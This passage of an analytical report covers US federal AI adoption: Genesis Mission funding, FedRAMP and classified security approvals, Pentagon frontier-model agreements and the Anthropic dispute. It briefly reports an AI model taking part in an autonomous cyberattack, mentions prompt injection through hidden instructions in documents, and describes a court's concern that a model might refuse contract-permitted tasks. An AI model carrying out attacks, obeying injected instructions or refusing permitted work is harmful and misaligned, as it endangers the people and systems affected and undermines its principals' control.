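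Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The House committee gave the new office no money but offered the Office of Science $125 million more than in 2026, with more support for AI work including Genesis, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*. It also asked for more detail on the programme's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's newsletter (AGU (2026)), which is reasonable before funding what Genesis director Darío Gil calls "a decade-long endeavor". The Senate committee's November draft capped Genesis-related work across three offices at about $467.8 million.

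Neither version was law at the start of December 2026. A continuing resolution signed by Trump on 2 September was due to expire on 11 December, and Congress had not completed any of the 12 annual bills. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) notes that the White House had reportedly suggested another extension to 31 March. Democrats were to take control of Congress in January, and a short extension would give them more influence over the final bills, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (Akin, 2026). Lawmakers had still not resolved the matter on 3 December, according to *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (The Rio Times, 2026).

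If a stopgap ran to 31 March, Genesis would have gone 16 months without its own budget line. If a call for proposals then opened the next day and took as long as the last one, projects would be selected in August 2027, more than 20 months after the order.

The programme has continued in the meantime because its existing research accounts stay open. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department announced $159 million in awards for larger projects on 8 October, a week into the stopgap. But Gil told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

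### One programme, many budgets

Genesis began in one department and now involves more than 15 agencies. A project on the causes of chronic disease is to use long-running health studies from the health department, chemical monitoring data from the Environmental Protection Agency, biological research from the National Science Foundation and computers from the Energy Department. Four appropriations bills fund these agencies. If Congress passes three and delays the fourth, the project could have computers but no new money to prepare the data.

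Funding can also be delayed after a bill passes. At the hearing where Kratsios described the $5 billion, lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that had been held up. He said he was not aware of the details.

Authority is similarly divided within the Energy Department. Six of its offices took part in the March call, while the National Nuclear Security Administration planned a separate process for security topics. On 10 April, 18 days before the first deadline, the department removed two offices from three research areas because those offices had no money in the call. It then dropped one of those areas and stopped accepting large projects in 12 others, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). Teams preparing proposals in the affected areas had to change their plans in the time left.

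### Contributions now, revenue later

Companies contribute mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as a single access point that helps members find partners, handles agreements and runs technical working groups. A company can therefore deal with one organisation instead of 17 national laboratories.

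Microsoft, for example, promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). A contributor earns little at first but may hope that researchers will become paying customers, or that the experience will help it win contracts. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, said that companies invest first and "then the revenue will flow" (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). However, nobody has guaranteed that revenue, and Sengupta works in the industry that hopes to benefit.

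This partnership model saves time because companies don't have to follow the budget calendar. Their pledges roughly tripled between July and November 2026, while Congress passed no energy budget for 2027. Researchers can also try several products on real problems before the department decides what to buy. If the credits cover new AI models as they come out, the department avoids being stuck with an old one.

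Credits cannot replace a public budget, though. Gil said that making scientific datasets ready for AI still required a huge effort, and that the laboratories had instruments to upgrade. Much of that work needs staff and equipment that only cash can buy.

The arrangement can also make the government dependent on its contributors. After three years of free credits, a laboratory may have built its software around one company's tools and trained its staff to use them. Switching would then be expensive, so the company could charge more. Pay-as-you-go pricing has already replaced one introductory offer to federal agencies, the $1 ChatGPT deal. Officials may also find it awkward to reject a large contributor when it later bids for a contract. Researchers could not always avoid these ties, because large teams needed an industry partner to apply to the March call.

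The department has said that anything produced for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on one type of hardware, and several of the contributors compete with one another. Both facts offer some protection against dependence on a single supplier, but only if researchers keep their work portable, which takes effort that a free product gives them little reason to make. The department could require large projects to run on a second supplier's system before it renews their funding. The time saved probably outweighs the risk of dependence in a nine-month trial, but if a laboratory will need a service for a decade, the department should know how it will pay for that service before it builds anything around donated credits.

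### The CHIPS Act had money from the start

Congress created a subsidy programme for chip factories in the United States in January 2021 but gave it no money for 19 months. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then provided $39 billion over five years, so the Commerce Department did not have to ask Congress for the money each year.

| Date | Event | Days since the act |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | President Biden signs the act | 0 |
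| 28 February 2023 | The Commerce Department opens the first call for applications | 203 |
| 11 December 2023 | First preliminary award: about $35 million for BAE Systems | 489 |
| 24 September 2024 | First final award: up to $123 million for Polar Semiconductor | 777 |

The first preliminary award for a factory subsidy took 16 months and the first final award took more than 25, even though the money was available from the start. Genesis selected its first projects within eight months of the executive order, but those selections were not final awards, and research grants are much simpler than factory subsidies.

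The preliminary agreements set out the expected size and main terms of an award without binding either side. Officials then examined the company's finances and construction plans, and the two sides negotiated which milestones would trigger payments. Companies had to accept ten-year limits on expanding chip production in China and other countries of concern. Those receiving more than $150 million also had to agree to share some of their profits if a project did much better than expected. Both sides also had to work through construction wages, training plans and environmental reviews. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about seven months to move from a preliminary agreement to a final one, and Intel took about eight.

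Companies could start building factories before these talks ended. They could claim a separate 25% tax credit without negotiating it, and TSMC had started building in Arizona in 2021. Because the subsidies were already funded, companies could also plan around a likely award more confidently than Genesis partners can plan around next year's budget. But the terms could still change, as they did in August 2025, when the Trump administration used Intel's unpaid grants to help buy a government stake of about 10% in the company.

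## Why can months pass between a signed contract and a usable system?

Even after a contract is signed and funded, an official has to accept the security risk before government staff can put official data into an AI model. The evidence for that decision can take months to prepare and review. For unclassified cloud services, the US government has cut one of the longest waits, a final review, from more than a year to about a month. Other parts of the process have changed less, and classified work adds several more steps.

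### From signature to a user's screen

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example has signed a contract for a model that summarises claims. The model runs on the company's servers, so claimants' records will leave the agency's network. Security staff first describe what data the system will hold, who can log in and what it connects to. They then grade the harm a breach would cause. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) lists the three federal levels as low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. Benefit claims would probably count as moderate.

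The company documents its protections and hires an independent assessor to test them. It then lists the weaknesses the assessor found and plans how to fix them. A senior agency official reads this package and decides whether to sign an authorisation to operate, which is the security approval milestone. Signing means that the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, not that the system is safe. The official sometimes sets conditions, such as a ban on uploading medical records. Technicians can then connect the service to the agency's login system and open accounts.

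GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies can share one assessment of a cloud service. On its traditional route, a company usually needed an agency to sponsor it. The sponsor reviewed the package and signed its own authorisation, then FedRAMP did a final review and listed the service for other agencies. The sponsor could in principle start work once it had signed, so a long queue at FedRAMP mainly delayed the other agencies.

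### Why each agency decides again

FedRAMP approval gives an agency evidence about a service's security, but the agency still has to accept the risk to its own data. One agency might use a chatbot to edit press releases while another connects it to tax records, so it can make sense for each agency to decide separately even when the servers are identical. Testing those servers again is harder to justify, and a 2022 law requires agencies to presume that FedRAMP's assessment is adequate.

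Many agencies reuse approvals. GAO counted 1,478 authorisations at the 24 main federal agencies in April 2023, about five for each of the 300 services FedRAMP had approved by then. But approvals under the new process spread more slowly. In May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed any packages from it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

The Defense Department has its own scale, called Impact Levels, for cloud services:

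| Impact Level | Data the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other data of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personal or export-controlled data |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

The Defense Department no longer uses Levels 1 and 3 of its security scale, which doesn't cover top-secret systems. A moderate FedRAMP approval is generally enough for Level 2, but the higher levels require further checks. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared computing, can issue a provisional authorisation for a service, but the military organisation that wants to use it then makes its own decision. A company can therefore have approval from a civilian agency and a contract with the Army but still lack permission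 to handle the Army's data.

### How much faster FedRAMP has become

FedRAMP began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025, while it was also clearing a backlog on the traditional route.

| | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's final review | Over a year, sometimes nearly two | Under 30 days by September 2025 |
| Approvals in a fiscal year | Fewer than 57 in 2024 | 144 in 2025 |
| Agency sponsor | Usually required | Not required under 20x |
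| Major changes to a service | Company asks and waits | Company can choose to notify instead |

The 30 days cover only FedRAMP's own review of a finished package, not the company's preparation, the independent assessment or each agency's decision. FedRAMP (2025) had previously expected the entire process to take a new service two to three years, even after it found a sponsor, so comparing that figure with 30 days would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

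The redesign also gets too much credit for faster approvals. GSA (2025) credited its modernisation, including 20x, with cutting approval times from over a year to about five weeks. But FedRAMP (2025) reported almost the same figure for the traditional agency route that July, when the first few 20x approvals had only just come through. In its account of the year, FedRAMP says it moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board also let reviewers concentrate on giving agencies the information they needed, instead of trying to remove all risk. Some of the time saved therefore came from FedRAMP doing less checking itself. That is reasonable where a sponsor has already examined the package, but it leaves more of the judgement to agencies.

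Under 20x, companies replace much of the written description with measured results, called Key Security Indicators, which software can often check. Most evidence about 20x so far comes from pilots. FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 12 initial approvals from 26 submissions in the first pilot and 8 from 14 in the second, with more to follow in both. These companies had unusual help. The first three in the second pilot, which had already succeeded in the first, each got five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting.

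FedRAMP expected to open the new process to the public by the end of March 2026, but it didn't release the rules until late June. The rules replace the old levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D resemble the old low, moderate and high levels. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that in November, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to complete the full process at Class C. That was more than 19 months after the announcement of 20x. Nearly 100 other products had started the process, including some from Anthropic.

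By then, no service had a Class D (high-level) certification through 20x. The high level typically covers police, emergency, financial and health systems, where agencies may have some of their most valuable uses for AI. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* puts the Class D pilot in the first half of fiscal year 2027, and the traditional route closes on 11 June 2027. If the pilot is delayed, companies could have little time to choose between the two routes.

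### What approval costs

GAO asked six agencies and 13 companies what they had spent on approvals between 2020 and 2022. The agencies' estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000 per service, with most between $69,000 and $400,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 across 27 services. Eight companies gave estimates between $300,000 and $3.7 million.

These figures are rough because the respondents counted different things. One company's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business included staff, contractors and new infrastructure in its $3 million. Either sum is minor for a leading AI company but could give a start-up without a government customer good reason to stay out of the market.

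Nobody can yet say whether 20x is cheaper. FedRAMP proposed collecting data on assessment costs in January 2026 but dropped the idea a month later. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), companies objected that the data was proprietary, and some commenters warned that companies might falsify it.

### The priority given to AI

In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services for federal workers. Under the criteria FedRAMP (2025) published, a company had to keep government data separate and have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the security requirements within two months and already be on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. A company still negotiating its first GSA contract therefore couldn't get priority.

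OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September 2025, with low-level approval planned by early November. According to its FedRAMP marketplace entry, it was certified on 9 January 2026, 129 days after it joined the list. For 43 of those days, the government was shut down and FedRAMP could not meet with companies. Moderate-level approval followed in April, more than eight months after GSA announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency.

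Even then, use was "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions", according to OpenAI. The marketplace entry shows only one agency authorisation for ChatGPT, but that count doesn't reliably show actual use. FedRAMP says it lacks data on how widely agencies use the pilot services, and it stopped displaying reuse figures in July 2026.

The approved product may also differ from the one staff know. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the government version initially lacks some commercial features. An agency whose plans depend on one of those features would have to wait past the approval date for a usable system.

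### When the model changes after approval

A traditional authorisation describes a system at one point in time and often lasts three years. AI companies may replace their main model several times in that period. If each replacement counts as a major change, staff may have to keep using the old model while officials review the new one.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that reviews of major changes took 4 to 12 months. A 12-month review would cancel the advantage of a contract that covers new models. The group's members had an interest in looser rules, but FedRAMP also describes these reviews as a bottleneck, caused by a few overburdened agency security teams. FedRAMP's remedy lets companies make changes and notify their customers without waiting for each change to be approved.

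OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies in August 2026 through the already approved ChatGPT service (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Agencies did not have to wait for a new product to be approved. But one of these models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. A new model can run on the same servers with the same encryption and logins, yet behave differently when someone hides malicious instructions in a document. Security checks on the cloud service may not catch this, so agencies also need to run their own tests of the model.

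Continuous authorisation is the more general remedy. An official approves the way a company builds, tests and monitors its system, and the approval stays valid while current evidence meets agreed standards. The Defense Department's 2022 policy requires continuous monitoring, active defence against attacks and a secure process for building software. For an AI model, an agency could add a fixed set of tests that each version must pass before staff receive it. It could then approve a routine update in days and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

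Continuous authorisation still requires somebody to read the evidence and act on it, and its automated checks cover only what their designers thought to measure. It suits a claims summariser, whose output a caseworker checks, better than an agent that can change payments by itself.

### Using a cloud that already has approval

An agency can avoid many of these steps by using a model inside a cloud it has already approved. For example, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon sells Anthropic's through its Bedrock service. The cloud company has already documented its buildings, networks, encryption and login controls, so assessors can concentrate on what the model adds. The agency may also be able to order the model under an existing cloud contract. The agency still has to check that its approval covers the new service and decide which data staff may use with it.

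This route can save months, but the agency then depends on two companies. The cloud provider decides when a new model reaches its government customers and which features it has. If the two companies have a dispute, the agency could lose the model even if it has paid its bills. If the agency moves to another cloud, it may have to repeat part of the security work.

Since 2 November 2026, the FedRAMP marketplace has listed the outside products that each service relies on and separated the certified ones from the rest, according to its change log. The change makes some dependencies easier for buyers to see. An agency that wants a usable alternative would still have to get a second model approved before it needs one.

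### What classified work adds

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. For secret or top-secret work, the company, its staff, the rooms and the computers all need separate approval. This applies to the uses planned in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks.

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information, and a government body or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Officials examine the company's ownership and foreign ties, and its key managers need clearances of their own. The facility clearance therefore takes at least as long as the slowest manager's clearance, unless the managers already have clearances or officials grant interim ones.

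Engineers who will see classified data need personnel clearances too. Investigators check their finances, foreign contacts, criminal records and past conduct, and an official then decides whether to grant the clearance. Normally only US citizens can get one, which excludes many people at AI companies. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days on average for the fastest 90% of cases. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of new top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, although that figure is now two years old.

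Work with the most sensitive intelligence also requires a room with controlled entry, soundproofing and protection against electronic eavesdropping, and an official must inspect and accredit the room. Renting space in an accredited building or working in the agency's own rooms is usually quicker for a company than building its own.

Finally, the model has to run on computers cut off from the internet. Engineers can't update it remotely or send error reports to the company's usual monitoring tools. Staff bring in each new version through a controlled transfer, check it for malicious code and test it again. Features that rely on web search stop working. Continuous authorisation can shorten the paperwork for an update, but staff still have to carry out the transfer.

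### Too few people to review the work

FedRAMP began fiscal year 2026 with nearly ten unfilled full-time posts and slightly fewer vacancies on its only support contract. It could not fill the government posts during a federal hiring freeze and called staffing its biggest risk. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* shows the effect on the first pilot, in which reviewers finished only 13 of the 26 packages before the phase ended.

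FedRAMP approved 144 services in fiscal year 2025 with almost all its staff working on reviews. At that rate, reviewing the nearly 100 products in process in November 2026 would take about eight months. Automated evidence should make each review quicker, but FedRAMP also has to monitor the services it has already approved.

Agencies have similar shortages. Some told GAO they lacked the money and staff to sponsor a service, and another trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, said several agencies sponsored none. Contracting offices are short of specialists too, as the Defense Department unit that turned down requests for production agreements found. Dropping the sponsor requirement helps because it gives agencies less work, but faster FedRAMP reviews don't help an agency whose only qualified security officer has 20 other systems to assess.

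### A worked timeline

In this example, the benefits agency signs on day 0 for a moderate-level service that doesn't have FedRAMP approval. The company has good security but has to prepare its evidence.

| Step | Days | What it has to wait for | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company prepares evidence and an assessor checks it | 0–60 | Nothing | Limit in FedRAMP's AI priority rules |
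| FedRAMP reviews the package | 60–90 | The evidence | Measured on the traditional route, a target under 20x |
| Agency decides whether to accept the risk | 90–120 | FedRAMP's review | Assumed |
| Technicians set up logins and test with invented claims | 0–45 | Nothing | Assumed |
| Agency writes rules and trains the first users | 45–75 | The test system | Assumed |
| Technicians open accounts for real claims | 120–125 | The risk decision and the training | Assumed |

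The agency first uses the system on day 125. The same work would take 200 days if the agency did every step in sequence. The first two steps could also run late, since a low-level approval for ChatGPT took 129 days, including the shutdown.

If the service already had FedRAMP approval, the first two steps would be unnecessary, but first use would come only 45 days earlier, on day 80. Setup and training would then take longer than the security decision. Under the old process, an agency waiting for a year-long final review would have reached first use on day 460 at the earliest, not counting the sponsor's own review.

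If a company has a facility clearance but needs more cleared engineers for a secret or top-secret version, clearing them takes 240 days, based on the 2024 average. Getting a room accredited takes 180 days and can happen at the same time. The remaining steps follow in order, with assumed durations: installation on isolated computers (45 days), a security assessment (60), the risk decision (30) and opening accounts (5). First use comes on day 380, or on day 140 if the engineers already had clearances and the room was ready.

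## How quickly did the US military get frontier models into use?

The US military opened a service with a frontier model to users on its unclassified networks in December 2025, about five months after signing agreements with four leading AI companies. By September 2026, more than two million people were using the service in a week. Progress was less even on classified networks, where some users had Anthropic's Claude early because an existing contractor supplied it. The Pentagon then got into a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses and spent about seven months removing the model.

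### Ceilings of $800 million, commitments of $8 million

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, and others with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), which limited what the government could spend but didn't oblige it to spend anything. The full sums depended on the office exercising all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025).

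The office committed far less than the contract ceilings at signature. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's newer name for the Defense Department), lists $1,999,998 for each of the three July awards. xAI seems to have signed as AIQ Phase LLC. OpenAI had received the same amount in June, so the four commitments came to just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceilings.

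Later commitments are hard to trace. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, still showed about $2 million committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Since the award, the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and its value had risen by one dollar. The true total could be higher, because the agreement is a flexible type called an "other transaction", which the government's main public spending website does not have to include. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* also reports a separate $3.5 million contract, which is larger than the commitment shown on HigherGov.

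The small sums probably helped the office move quickly. It used research money from the fiscal 2025 budget, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to fund a new programme. The procurement lead time is unknown, because HigherGov lists the awards as openly competed but doesn't link them to a request for offers.

### What the agreements bought

The Pentagon did not say at first which missions the companies would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). More detail emerged in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. The department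 was therefore paying to have models adapted to its work, which takes longer than buying a finished chatbot.

All four agreements also provide for two-way information sharing. A company can learn where its model fails on military tasks, and officials can learn what the model can do, which they might not learn under an ordinary software licence. The agreements also cover tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented scenario.

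Later amendments expanded the work. OpenAI signed one on 27 February 2026 that covers classified networks and lets its engineers work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations. These engineers should shorten the time between installing a system and using it productively, because they can fix problems on the spot. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes them as already having security clearances. The department also avoided setting up a separate agreement by amending an existing one.

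Even the released documents leave some terms in doubt. One version of an earlier amendment calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that rarely turns down a request. On 6 February, both sides signed a document accepting an expanded version of that amendment. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that The Intercept received a draft, and the Pentagon supports this account. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the text as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Nobody outside the two organisations can settle this without the final contract.

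### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI tools. The platform began with Google's Gemini and can handle data up to Impact Level 5, which includes sensitive but unclassified information.

The number of people who had tried GenAI.mil grew quickly, from 80,000 at launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) to more than one million by 9 February (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported more than 2 million users in one week, about two-thirds of the intended users. This weekly figure is much better evidence of regular use than the earlier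 totals.

Constantin described the 1.5 million users in June as daily users, which is hard to believe. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) quotes the department as saying that 1.3 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 100 million prompts would be only about 77 per person, or one every two days.

User numbers also don't show how much the service helped. In early reviews collected in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some staff praised it for writing memos and making slides, while others doubted it could do much more. Some staff already had military chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT before GenAI.mil. By September 2026, GenAI.mil had about half a million "power users", according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). They may account for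 much of the benefit, depending on how the department defines "power user".

Adding more models to GenAI.mil took months. The department announced ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February, but in mid-June OpenAI was still planning to roll it out in July, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). If OpenAI kept to that plan, users got ChatGPT about five months after the announcement and more than a year after the company's first agreement. Security approval is one likely reason for the delay, since Level 5 requires more checks than the civilian approval ChatGPT received in April.

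### How Claude reached classified users earlier

In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analysis company, to bring Claude into secure government systems, R&D World reported. The partnership came eight months before Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement and more than 15 months before OpenAI's classified amendment. Claude became one of the few frontier models available for classified work, largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot.

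*A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Palantir was already approved for classified operations. Palantir had cleared employees and security arrangements in place, so it could add Claude to software that military staff were using. Having these ready saved 240 days in the earlier worked timeline for a classified system, and a new supplier can get much of that advantage by working through an established contractor.

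The partnership may not explain all of Claude's lead. Biddle notes that OpenAI's terms banned military use until about two years ago, and that Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later. Either company might have reached classified users sooner if it had sought the work earlier.

Supplying a model through an existing contractor can also make it harder to control or remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A company that knows so little about how its model is used will struggle to enforce limits on that use. If the government later wants to drop the model, the contractor may have to rebuild part of its product, and users will have to change how they work.

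### The dispute over permitted use

In early 2026, the department tried to extend its AI agreements across classified networks and have them allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human making the decision.

On weapons, Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough. Its case on surveillance was partly that, as Amodei said, the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine a person's location, finances and search history into a detailed account of their life. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) explains that the legality of analysing Americans' data on this scale is unclear. An agreement limited to lawful uses might therefore allow the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

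The department replied that a private supplier should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought. It also asked companies to trust its oversight and said the contested uses would be illegal anyway. If so, a contractual ban would seem to restrict the department only where the two sides could disagree about what counts as surveillance or autonomy. In those cases, officials might not want a company's interpretation to hold up an operation they consider lawful.

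In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi argues that an "all lawful use" clause could also stop a company from deliberately building a model that refuses lawful requests. He also says that defence contracts routinely include limits on use, which would weaken the department's objection in principle.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to yield, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The department made the designation in March, the first against an American company, according to Noury.

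OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same day. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in the afternoon that a deal was emerging and announced it a few hours later, as Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported. The two sides were amending an existing contract, so they did not negotiate everything in one afternoon. They had to revise the deal within days to add a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

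Google followed in late April. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describe the main differences:

| Company | Permitted uses | Control over the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, whether or not the law allows them | Anthropic builds limits into the model |
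| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with surveillance limits added later | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |
| Google | All lawful use | Google reportedly agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request |

OpenAI says its signed agreement also rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to prevent much the same things, but OpenAI was willing to rely more on existing law and its own technical safeguards.

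### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in courts in San Francisco and Washington, DC. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them on 26 March and ruled largely in the company's favour on 27 August. She found the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also found the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have explained.

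In the Washington case, which concerned a designation under a different rule, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, because the company already builds restrictions into the model. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that a supplier can pose a risk without bad motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

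The majority's concern applies even on a network cut off from the internet. Anthropic could not easily change a model installed there, but the model would still refuse what it was trained to refuse. The concern is therefore reasonable for a military buyer, though testing each version before installation could reduce the risk without a ban on the supplier.

After the appeal ruling, the department could keep removing Claude and prevent contractors from using it in military work. The ruling did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

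### How long it took to replace Claude

The department quickly signed up other suppliers. On 1 May, 63 days after the break with Anthropic, it announced agreements with seven companies for classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Oracle became the eighth. The published security scale ends at Level 6, so "Level 7" presumably refers to more highly classified systems.

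These announcements did not mean that eight systems were ready. The Pentagon disclosed no financial terms, and Reflection had not yet released a model. Its spokeswoman called the deal a "shared understanding" and a first step. In July, Edwards repeated a report that GenAI.mil already hosted tools from OpenAI, Google and others at Levels 6 and 7. But in the same article, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said the department was still "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. The original report may have been based on signed agreements rather than working systems.

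Removing Claude took much longer than signing its replacements. Hegseth's ban was supposed to take effect immediately, but Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. In late August, a government lawyer said the Pentagon aimed to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. That would be 215 days after the ban. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, AI task horizons would more than triple in that time.

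The removal date alone doesn't show how long replacement took. Some units may have had a good substitute by spring, while others may have stopped using Claude before they had one.

The dispute did not delay every part of the programme. GenAI.mil was already running on Gemini, and losing Claude gave the department a reason to sign with other companies sooner. The disruption mainly affected classified users who had a working system and contractors who had built Claude into their products. Much of it came from the decision to ban Anthropic. The department could have added other suppliers and kept Claude for existing work until the replacements were ready, but it would have had to keep relying on a company it no longer trusted.

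### Which steps were fast

The table uses the 2025 agreements as the starting point for GenAI.mil, although it is unclear which contracts pay for the models on the platform. Agencies can also buy Gemini through the General Services Administration (GSA).

| Milestone | Gemini on GenAI.mil | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | OpenAI on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | December 2025 | 9 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
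| Signature | July 2025 | June 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Money committed | About $2 million at signature | About $2 million at signature | Not public |
| Security approval | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| First use | December 2025 | Planned for July 2026 | Not public |
| Full capacity | About two-thirds of intended users in one week by September 2026 | Not public | Not public |

The department signed agreements and made small payments quickly, and Gemini reached its first users within about five months. But ChatGPT was expected to arrive more than a year after OpenAI's first agreement. The department saved time when it could amend an existing contract, use money already in the budget or work through an approved contractor.

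Without the approval dates, it is difficult to explain why some steps were slower. If officials approved ChatGPT in March, for example, most of the wait until July came from technical or contractual work. If they approved it in late June, faster security reviews could have saved months. For classified networks, even the total wait is unknown, because the department has announced when companies signed but not when staff first used their models.

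## How quickly can government and industry build AI computing capacity together?

Lux, the first computer built under the US Energy Department's new co-investment model, opened to scientists 385 days after the department announced it. That was fast for a public supercomputer but more than seven months later than promised. Two larger machines, which the department announced a day after Lux, have made less visible progress. The AI company xAI says it built a far bigger cluster in 122 days, but it used an empty factory and brought in its own gas turbines.

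### Lux was late, and nobody has said why

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee already ran Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, when it agreed to host Lux. HPE built the new machine, and AMD supplied its chips, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the AI work. The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) that co-investment would cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months".

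| Date | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | The Energy Department announces Lux for early 2026 | 0 |
| 31 March 2026 | "Early 2026" ends, on a generous reading | 155 |
| 22 July 2026 | AMD still describes Lux as under construction | 268 |
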